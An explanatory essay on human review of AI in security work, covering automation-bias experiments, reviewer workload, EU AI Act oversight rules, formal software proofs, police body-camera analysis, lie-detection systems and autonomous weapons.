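People can trust a machine too much (automation bias) or reject its good advice (algorithm aversion). Both mistakes have contributed to deaths. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), failures in the Patriot missile's automated identification system, which operators were used to leaving on its automatic settings, helped cause two accidents that killed three people in 2003. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

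Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice. In each of 10 rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from a picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People who knew least about AI changed their answer after about 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the strongest. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the figures include changes that corrected a mistake, so they measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them. The 16% figure is also based on only 25 participants, those who answered both knowledge questions correctly.

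In 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the first survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the other group. Those percentages also count rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the other group.

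Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish that, because the cadets took the test three years after the public did and were better at recognising aircraft (77% correct in practice, compared with 52%). The difference remained, however, after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas the young members of the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Reviewers may therefore benefit from knowing how well their software has performed, if they have learned to use that information.

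Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates their aversion to AI, because it seems to include people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. Only about half of the advice was correct, so 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations.

The experiment did not test whether people fail to act when no alarm sounds. That failure may matter more for a guard who has stopped watching the ordinary video feeds. Better software could make the problem worse. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

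### How explanations affect reviewers

A company might hope that reviewers will catch more mistakes if the software explains each alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displayed confidence levels made a significant difference to how well people performed with AI. However, overall performance can stay the same while reviewers become more trusting. Suppose that 80 of 100 alarms are right:

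| | Right alarms accepted | Wrong alarms accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 |

In this invented example, explanations lead reviewers to accept more alarms, both correct and false. The number of correct decisions doesn't change, but guards stop six more innocent people. Researchers therefore have to report responses to right and wrong advice separately to show whether explanations help.

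Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best way to reduce automation bias is to make people question the output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

An explanation is most useful when it gives the reviewer something to check. If the explanation is that the till has no payment for a bottle, a guard can check that within a minute. An explanation that the customer looked furtive only leads the guard to rewatch the clip with that idea in mind. A heat map on the customer's hand has a similar drawback, because it draws attention to the movement that the software may have misinterpreted.

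### A thousand alarms a day

At the medium threshold, the detector in the station example raised about 1,000 alarms a day. Checking each for one minute would take nearly 17 hours, or more than two shifts without a break. If a third of the alarms came during two hours of heavy traffic, the station would need three people at the screens to keep up. If each check took five minutes, enough for a phone call, the day's alarms would take 83 hours.

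One reviewer working seven hours a day can do 420 one-minute checks. A station with one reviewer could raise the threshold until only 420 cases a day need review, but it would then miss more attackers. The penalty for referring a case in Chow's rule also isn't fixed in practice, because each extra referral delays every case behind it in the queue.

Tired reviewers can also perform badly without anyone noticing. Overall accuracy is as misleading for them as it was for the detector, because someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time. Managers would need to know how reviewers handled the nine alarms about attackers.

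### What reviewers need

A reviewer needs evidence that the software didn't have. Asking for the reviewer's judgement before revealing the software's helps, but in the aircraft experiments some people who answered first still abandoned a correct answer. A till record or a phone call gives the reviewer better grounds for disagreeing. Collecting that evidence takes time, so an employer that wants it has to allow five minutes for each check rather than one.

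Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the software, both formally and in practice. If a manager requires guards to write a reason for every alarm they dismiss but not for those they accept, busy guards will soon learn to accept alarms.

Finally, the reviewers' decision has to reach the people who will act on it. In Baltimore County it didn't, and armed police confronted a student over an alarm that the reviewers had already cancelled.

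### Oversight and explanation in European law

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. According to Holistic AI, an AI governance company, Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to ensure that overseers have the competence, training, authority and support they need.

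*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming automation bias in the Act. A practical difficulty is that the developer can build in a warning about this bias, but the employer decides how many alarms one person must check in an hour.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The waiver therefore covers uses where a false match could lead to an arrest.

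These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The earlier dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Systems already in use when the duties begin are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

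Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made using AI. The European Commission's *Article 86* page says the right covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

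The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86 by name. Under the amended timetable on Holistic AI's *Article 113* page, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, like other provisions without a date of their own. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. On that reading, nobody can use the right yet, though a court might disagree.

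People already have a similar right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a ruling on a customer in Austria who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month. The phone operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how. It could be appropriate to give a counterfactual explanation, which says how far different data would have changed the result, but handing over an algorithm is not enough.

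The explanation must also describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". A plausible reason written by a language model may not meet that standard if something else produced the decision. A company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that the GDPR right may limit Article 86's practical effect. Article 86 could still matter where a person reviews the software's output, because it covers decisions that people base on that output. A company may argue that such decisions fall outside the GDPR right, which concerns automated decisions. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, insists that explanations must enable people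 to challenge a decision. To do that, a shopper would need to know what triggered the alarm and what evidence the reviewer had checked.

### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring people to oversee an algorithm they can't reliably correct creates a false sense of security. Agencies can then adopt flawed software they might otherwise have rejected, and avoid responsibility when it causes harm.

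One reply is that the AI Act requires human oversight in addition to good software. Under Article 14, oversight should reduce risks, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Review can also work, as it did in Roseville, where dispatchers and officers had a licence plate to check and enough time to do so.

The Roseville example is a weaker answer to Green's objection when the software judges intentions, because reviewers often have nothing like a licence plate to compare. It also doesn't show that reviewers at other agencies do as well. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. Green's objection therefore applies most strongly to agencies that appoint reviewers but never test them.

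A shop could test its reviewers by asking staff to pose as customers who pay for a bottle but pack it in a way that triggers the alarm. If reviewers accepted 15 of 50 such alarms, the manager could estimate that they wrongly accept about 30% of alarms like these. The shop would also have to stage some thefts, because a reviewer who dismissed every alarm would make no mistakes on the customers who paid.

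## Which security tasks can be delegated

A shop that tests its reviewers may find that they accept many of the software's mistakes. It can give them more time and better evidence, or stop using the software for that job. Both are expensive, so it helps to know in advance which tasks need close supervision. Five questions separate them fairly well:

1. Does the task require a judgement of intention? If so, the same input may fit several answers, and a better model won't change that.
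2. Can somebody check the output? A dispatcher can compare a licence plate with a photograph, but has nothing to compare with "looked hostile".
3. How rare is the target? If it is very rare, most alarms may be false even when the software is accurate.
4. How harmful is an error, and can anyone reverse it? A guard can apologise for an unnecessary question, but nobody can undo a shooting.
5. Can the person affected contest the result? They have to know that it exists, what it rests on and whom to tell.

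The second question probably deserves the most weight. If software is wrong with probability e, and a check accepts a wrong answer with probability a, the chance of an uncaught error is e × a. Software that fails nine times in ten is safe if the check almost never accepts a wrong answer. Software that fails one time in ten is more dangerous if tired reviewers accept half of its mistakes, because 5% of its answers are then wrong but accepted. Such a check finds only wrong answers, not what the software left out.

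### Ten tasks compared

These answers describe typical cases, and a particular site may differ.

| Task | Judges intention? | Can someone check the output? | Is the target rare? | Worst error | Can those affected contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a software property | No | Yes, with a program | Does not apply | False confidence in faulty software | Yes, if the proof is public |
| Finding bugs | No | Yes, by reproducing the flaw | Varies | A flaw that attackers find first | Yes, developers can reject a report |
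| Counting a crowd | No | Yes, by recounting | Dangerous crowding is | A fatal crush | Seldom needed, as it singles nobody out |
| Detecting entry to a closed area | No | Yes, on camera | Usually | A death on the tracks | Yes, by showing permission |
| Searching footage | Depends on the search | Yes for clips found, no for clips missed | Often | Lost or misleading evidence | Only with access to the footage |
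| Sorting network alerts | Sometimes | Partly, from other records | Very | A missed attack | Rarely, as employees may not know |
| Spotting a weapon | No | Usually, if the object is visible | Very | Armed police confronting an innocent person | Too late to prevent the harm |
| Flagging suspicious behaviour | Yes | Rarely | Very | Repeated stops of innocent people | Hardly, as there is no fact to disprove |
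| Assessing a threat | Yes | Often only from later events | Very | A preventable killing, or an armed raid on a harmless person | Usually only afterwards |
| Using force | Often | Usually only afterwards | Usually | Death | No |

The answers suggest a division of work:

| Task | AI may do alone | A person must confirm | Should not be delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a software property | Write the proof and run the checker | That the property and the model of the computer are the right ones | Declaring the software safe in general |
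| Finding bugs | Search code, reproduce flaws, draft patches | Each flaw before reporting it, each patch before release | Deciding whose live systems to attack as a test |
| Counting a crowd | Count continuously and warn staff | The picture, before closing an entrance | Ordering police to disperse people |
| Detecting entry to a closed area | Raise the alarm, play a recorded warning | Who is there and whether they have permission | Penalising them |
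| Searching footage | Rank and retrieve clips | Every clip that staff use, and a sample of the rest | Concluding that an event never happened |
| Sorting network alerts | Group and rank alerts, close well-understood harmless ones | Serious alerts, and a sample of the closed ones | Disciplining an employee |
| Spotting a weapon | Send the picture to a reviewer | That the object is a weapon | Sending armed police |
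| Flagging suspicious behaviour | Report a visible event, such as an item going into a bag | Facts from elsewhere, such as a missing payment | Accusing or detaining someone |
| Assessing a threat | Bring a conversation to a reviewer's attention | Context, means and timing | Deciding whether to call the police |
| Using force | Intercept incoming missiles within limits a commander has set | The place, the duration and the type of target | Selecting people as targets |

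Spotting a weapon and counting a crowd are both perception tasks, but they need different supervision because their errors have different consequences. A false crowd warning sends a steward to check a platform, while a false weapon alarm can lead armed police to confront a teenager, as happened in Baltimore County.

The table limits the software's role in detecting suspicious behaviour to reporting visible events, which staff can check. Intrusion detection produced the French trial's most useful results for much the same reason.

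### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Programmers often look for crashes by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs. A year of fuzzing without a crash is encouraging, but fuzzing can't cover every input the way a mathematical proof can. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude turned existing fuzz tests into proofs.

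A fuzz test passes data to a library through a particular entry point. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 such entry points in 123 open-source libraries that the compiled program would exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. Testing could not have established this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

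The proofs run to about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). People couldn't review that much text, but they don't have to, because the small core of a program called Rocq checks each step and rejects any that doesn't follow. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that proof writing suits language models because it doesn't matter if they make things up when the checker will force them to try again. Here e can be high because a is close to zero.

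Attempting the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude patched bugs as it worked. A proof about patched code covers only that version, so users don't get the guarantee until they install the patch.

The proofs assume that the program runs in a single thread, loads no outside code while running and has a fixed amount of memory. They also assume that Linux and the RISC-V processor behave as the researchers modelled them. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026), who works for the security company Zellic, notes that x86 chips are much more widely used than RISC-V chips and announces a proof covering a complete x86 program. This announcement came eight days after Anthropic's post, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last long.

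A limit that is harder to overcome is that a proof covers only the property someone chose to state. Claude could correctly prove that a login function that accepts every password never crashes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification, but the password example supports their argument. Anthropic avoided much of this difficulty by using fuzz tests, which already come with a modest property to prove.

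For stronger properties, someone has to write down what correct behaviour is. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the format's published standard. It had no such standard to rely on when it wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that the interpreter matched a formal description of the language. That proof could not show whether the interpreter also matched ordinary Python, so the researchers compared the two on 1.7 million random programs. They agreed on 99.95%, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases.

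Bug finding also passes most of the five tests, but its output needs more human work. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found over 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. A program can reproduce a crash, but a person still has to judge whether an attacker could use it and whether a patch breaks something else. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) says this checking and patching is now the bottleneck. In Anthropic's own search, outside security firms help assess what Claude finds, and developers hear about a flaw once it has been validated (Anthropic, 2026). A search that finds no flaws is also much weaker evidence than a proof.

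### Sorting New York police recordings

In 2013, a federal court found that the New York Police Department's stop-and-frisk practices violated the US Constitution and appointed an independent monitor. The current monitor, Denerstein (2026), has filed a study by Voigt, Camp and colleagues that used AI to look for stops officers had not reported.

New York law divides street encounters into four levels. At the first two, the officer may ask questions but the person is free to leave. At the third, called a stop, the officer detains the person, which requires reasonable suspicion and a written report. The fourth is an arrest or summons. Officers recorded about 4.7 million videos of such encounters in 2023, while the monitor's team reviews about 575 encounters a quarter. An officer who labels a stop as a casual conversation is therefore unlikely to be caught.

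The researchers used transcripts of the recordings. They trained models on encounters that retired judges or the monitor's experts had already classified, so that the models learned which words distinguish a detention from a conversation. Each test contained equal numbers of both kinds of case, which means that guessing would score 50%:

| What the model had to distinguish | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Properly documented stops from low-level encounters | 91.0% |
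| Stops from low-level encounters, in all the data | 81.7% |
| Unreported stops from real low-level encounters | 72.9% |
| Unconstitutional stops from constitutional ones | 71.6% |

The University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* (2026) reports accuracy of about 72% to 91%. The highest figure is for identifying stops that officers documented, the least useful task because the department already knows about those stops. The monitor needs to find unreported stops, and the model was right 73% of the time on that task.

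The model's accuracy would be far too low to justify disciplining anyone. In an earlier study of New York recordings, about 3% of the encounters that officers had labelled as low-level included a stop. If the model is equally accurate on encounters with and without a stop, then among 1,000 such encounters it would flag about 22 of the 30 unreported stops, along with 263 ordinary conversations. Only about 8% of the flagged encounters would include an unreported stop.

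The same model is valuable for choosing which recordings a person should watch first. If the monitor's team had reviewed its sample in the order the model suggested, the first quarter would have contained over half of the unreported stops, compared with a quarter of them in a random order. An error wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and the reviewer can check the model's judgment against the recording.

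Nearly half of the unreported stops could still be in the remaining three-quarters, so the monitor would have to keep sampling those at random to measure what the model misses. The researchers describe their results as a lower bound because better transcripts should help. The automatic transcripts contained about 31 errors per 100 words and were poor at showing who was speaking. But officers might also learn which phrases raise the score and avoid them, and better transcripts wouldn't solve that problem.

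Whether a person was detained depends largely on what the officers said and did and how the person responded, so the study did not have to establish what the officers intended. The models rated encounters with Black and Hispanic people as 5 to 11 percentage points more likely to be stops than similar encounters with white people and others, after the researchers allowed for factors such as local crime. According to the report, this is consistent with unequal treatment but does not establish discriminatory intent.

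Some of the findings required only counting. Of the 2023 encounters in which officers had documented a request for consent to search, 12.7% included the word "consent" and 16.8% included "mind", as in "do you mind if I check?" A "no" to that question could mean either permission or refusal. Anyone with access to the recordings can check these counts by listening.

### Readiness levels for police video in the UK

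Mustafa and Husain turn their results on British police recordings into rules by proposing two readiness levels. At the "Assistive" level, a person checks the output before relying on it. At the "Verify" level, a person compares every output they use with the source.

They put knife identification at the first level. An analyst confirms which catalogue entry matches a seized knife and treats the match as a lead, not as evidence. All of the software's output on body-worn video belongs at the second level. An officer could use its timestamps to jump to a search or an arrest, but would have to watch that part before putting it on record. Without independent human and legal review, the outputs should not inform an arrest, a disciplinary finding or a review of force.

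Both levels require a person, so they differ less than their names suggest. The main difference is how much work the check involves.

Mustafa and Husain propose the levels but did not test them with reviewers. They acknowledge that checking every output may shift work rather than reduce it, and that a timestamp can make a wrong claim look already checked. They also cite a randomised trial in which software that drafted police reports from body-camera audio did not speed up report writing.

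"Verify" also has a gap, because a reviewer who checks every reported event will catch invented ones but won't see an event that the software missed, such as an officer's punch. Somebody therefore has to watch more than the marked clips of any recording that could decide a case. The person filmed may have the strongest motive to check, but according to Mustafa and Husain, people in the footage rarely see the output or the recording. A defence solicitor would have to know that software had produced a claim before asking for the software's error rates.

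### Screening for emotion or deceit

Some products claim to detect emotions or lies from a person's face instead of interpreting their actions. The most thorough review of the underlying science is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, who had previously disagreed with one another about emotion. They asked whether people reliably make a particular face when they feel a particular emotion, and whether they make that face only when they feel that emotion.

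Facial expressions don't indicate emotion, and emotion doesn't indicate danger, reliably enough to support emotion-recognition products. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. Angry people do scowl more often than chance would predict, but software that labels every scowl as anger would misread many people and miss most of the angry ones. It would also be of little use for detecting danger, because a furious passenger may only have missed a train, and an attacker may be calm.

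American airports tried a version of this with people instead of software. From 2007, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) spent about $900 million on officers who watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2013 that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. It recommended that the TSA limit future funding for the programme.

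An earlier audit, in 2010, reported that officers sent about 152,000 passengers for extra screening between 2004 and 2008. This led to about 1,100 arrests, mostly for immigration offences, outstanding warrants and false documents, and none for terrorism. If any arrest counts as a success, the precision was 0.7%. In a government study, TSA officers found more high-risk passengers than random selection did, but the auditors considered the study too flawed to show that the programme worked.

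In 2017, the auditors examined the TSA's revised list of 36 behavioural signs. Only three of the 178 sources the TSA had cited in support of the signs provided valid evidence, and 28 of the signs had none. Software trained to detect the same signs would detect them more consistently, but those 28 would still lack valid evidence.

The European Union paid about €4.5 million for iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 and held trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers answered questions from an animated border guard while software analysed their tiny facial movements for signs of lying. In an early laboratory test on 32 people, the software was correct about three-quarters of the time, but the participants were playing roles, so the liars had little to lose if they were caught.

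Even if the software were that accurate at a real border, its alarms would be nearly useless. If one traveller in 1,000 is lying about something serious, it would flag about 250 honest people for every such liar, and miss one liar in four. A journalist for *The Intercept* tried the system at the Hungarian border in 2019 and answered every question honestly, but it classified four of her 16 answers as false. One traveller can't establish an error rate, but her result is consistent with the laboratory rate.

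Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents. The EU's General Court gave him only partial access in 2021, and he lost his appeal in 2023. A traveller who wanted to dispute a result would have been in an even weaker position.

Later research has not supported using AI to detect lies. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (2025), Markowitz and Levine had AI models judge recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth. In one set of interviews, the AI identified about 86% of the lies but only 20% of the true statements, because it judged most statements to be lies. With equal numbers of each, that comes to an overall accuracy of 53%, about the same as people usually achieve.

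Software that analyzes written statements has done somewhat better. In a 2024 study, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues trained a classifier that was right about two-thirds of the time, more often than human judges. They found that people are normally reluctant to accuse others of lying, but the minority who asked for the software's prediction followed it consistently, even when that meant accusing someone. A lie detector that is wrong about a third of the time could therefore lead to more false accusations by removing the reluctance that protects honest people.

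### What EU law bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned several uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Five of the bans bear on security:

| Banned use | Exceptions |
|---|---|
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime |
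| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, religion, political opinions, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data |
| Building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras | None |
| Identifying people remotely and in real time in public places, for policing | Searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in listed serious crimes |

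The police can use the last set of exceptions only if national law allows it, and they normally need permission in advance from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without permission and apply for it within 24 hours.

The ban on reading emotions protects employees and students, so an employer may not monitor a cashier's mood, but it does not mention customers. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a supermarket or bank may use cameras to detect suspicious customers, for example to conclude that somebody is about to commit a robbery, if it tracks no employees and has sufficient safeguards. This use fails more of the five tests than monitoring the cashier does, because the system must judge whether someone intends to do something very rare, and the customer may never learn of it.

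The Act does not ban lie detectors at borders either. It lists polygraphs and similar tools for police and migration authorities as high-risk, which will bring duties such as human oversight from December 2027. Emotion recognition is also high-risk, and its definition includes inferring intentions from biometric data. Lawmakers evidently recognised the problem of inferring intentions but chose to regulate most such uses rather than ban them. None of these rules covers AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

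### Autonomous force

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has switched it on. Ships have used such weapons for decades against incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. The dispute is about how far governments may extend the use of these weapons.

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it called for limits on the type of target, on how long and over what area the weapon operates, and on use near civilians. It also said a person should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

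Its reasoning starts from how these weapons work. The user activates a weapon with a general description of a target, such as an object of a certain shape and speed, and does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. A commander can still foresee roughly what will happen if the targets are missiles over open sea. If the targets are people, the description has to distinguish a fighter from someone who is surrendering or wounded, or from a farmer carrying a tool. The laws of war protect people who have surrendered, and recognising a surrender requires judging what someone intends.

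The United States permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. Exempt weapons include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against missiles. Like the United States, Britain and Russia have argued that existing law is sufficient and have opposed a new treaty.

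These governments have a serious humanitarian argument. In a paper for talks in Geneva in 2018, the United States argued that automation could make attacks more precise and reduce harm to civilians. Because a machine has no life to protect, it can wait in situations where a frightened soldier may shoot at a movement. The US also holds that a commander can exercise human judgement in advance, by deciding where, when and against what to release a weapon.

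The two sides largely agree about missile defence. They differ on whether a decision made before launch is enough when the target is a person whose behaviour may change afterwards. A soldier who drops a rifle five minutes after launch changes what the law requires, and the commander could not have accounted for that beforehand. Machines may kill fewer civilians, but armies would struggle to measure this because they often cannot establish who the dead were. The Red Cross has the better argument about attacks on people, because an error is irreversible, the victim cannot contest it, and nobody has shown that software can reliably recognise a surrender.

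### Comparing software with the people it would replace

A good argument for delegating more is that people do these jobs badly. In New York, police supervisors flagged 2% of stops as unlawful in the second quarter of 2025, while the monitor judged 9% of a sample unlawful. In one 2022 audit of special units, supervisors approved every stop, but the monitor found only 63% lawful. According to ABC News, undercover testers in 2015 got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

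People also tire, and experiments on radar operators in the 1940s showed that watchers miss more signals after about half an hour. They have biases that nobody can inspect or switch off. A developer can run a program on 10,000 recorded cases, compare its errors for different groups and correct every copy overnight, which no employer can do with its guards.

Many tasks also go undone. The New York researchers argue in Vital City that even with a huge effort, a monitor can review only a couple of thousand of the nearly five million videos recorded each year. Without imperfect software, the rest would get no review at all, so demanding perfection would in effect leave those stops unexamined.

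Software can beat professionals at some predictions about people. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared an algorithm with New York judges who decided which defendants to release before trial. They estimated that following the algorithm could have cut the number jailed by up to 42% without increasing crime. The figure is an estimate because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, but the researchers tested it in several ways.

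This argument defeats the common objection that software makes mistakes. It justifies wider use of AI for searching footage, watching closed areas and ranking cases for audit, where managers can measure how well both the software and the staff perform. To compare them fairly, managers would run the software alongside the staff for some months without showing the staff its verdicts. Someone who hasn't seen either verdict would then judge a sample of cases, including some that both had dismissed.

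The argument for delegation is weaker when the task is judging intentions. The New York algorithm predicted events that a court records, such as a failure to appear. A shopper's intention often leaves no such record, so nobody can establish that a program judges it better than a guard does.

Replacing guards with a program also changes the pattern of errors. A prejudiced guard affects the customers of one shop, and a colleague may object, whereas a program with the same prejudice would affect customers at all hours in every shop that uses it. A customer whom it misreads in one branch would probably be misread in other branches too. The program could have a lower average error rate than the guards even if most of its errors affected a small group of people, so a comparison has to count how often the same people are wrongly flagged.

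People's poor record at detecting lies doesn't justify automating the task. If neither airport staff nor software can reliably tell liars from nervous travellers, an airport can stop screening for deceit and spend the money on finding weapons.
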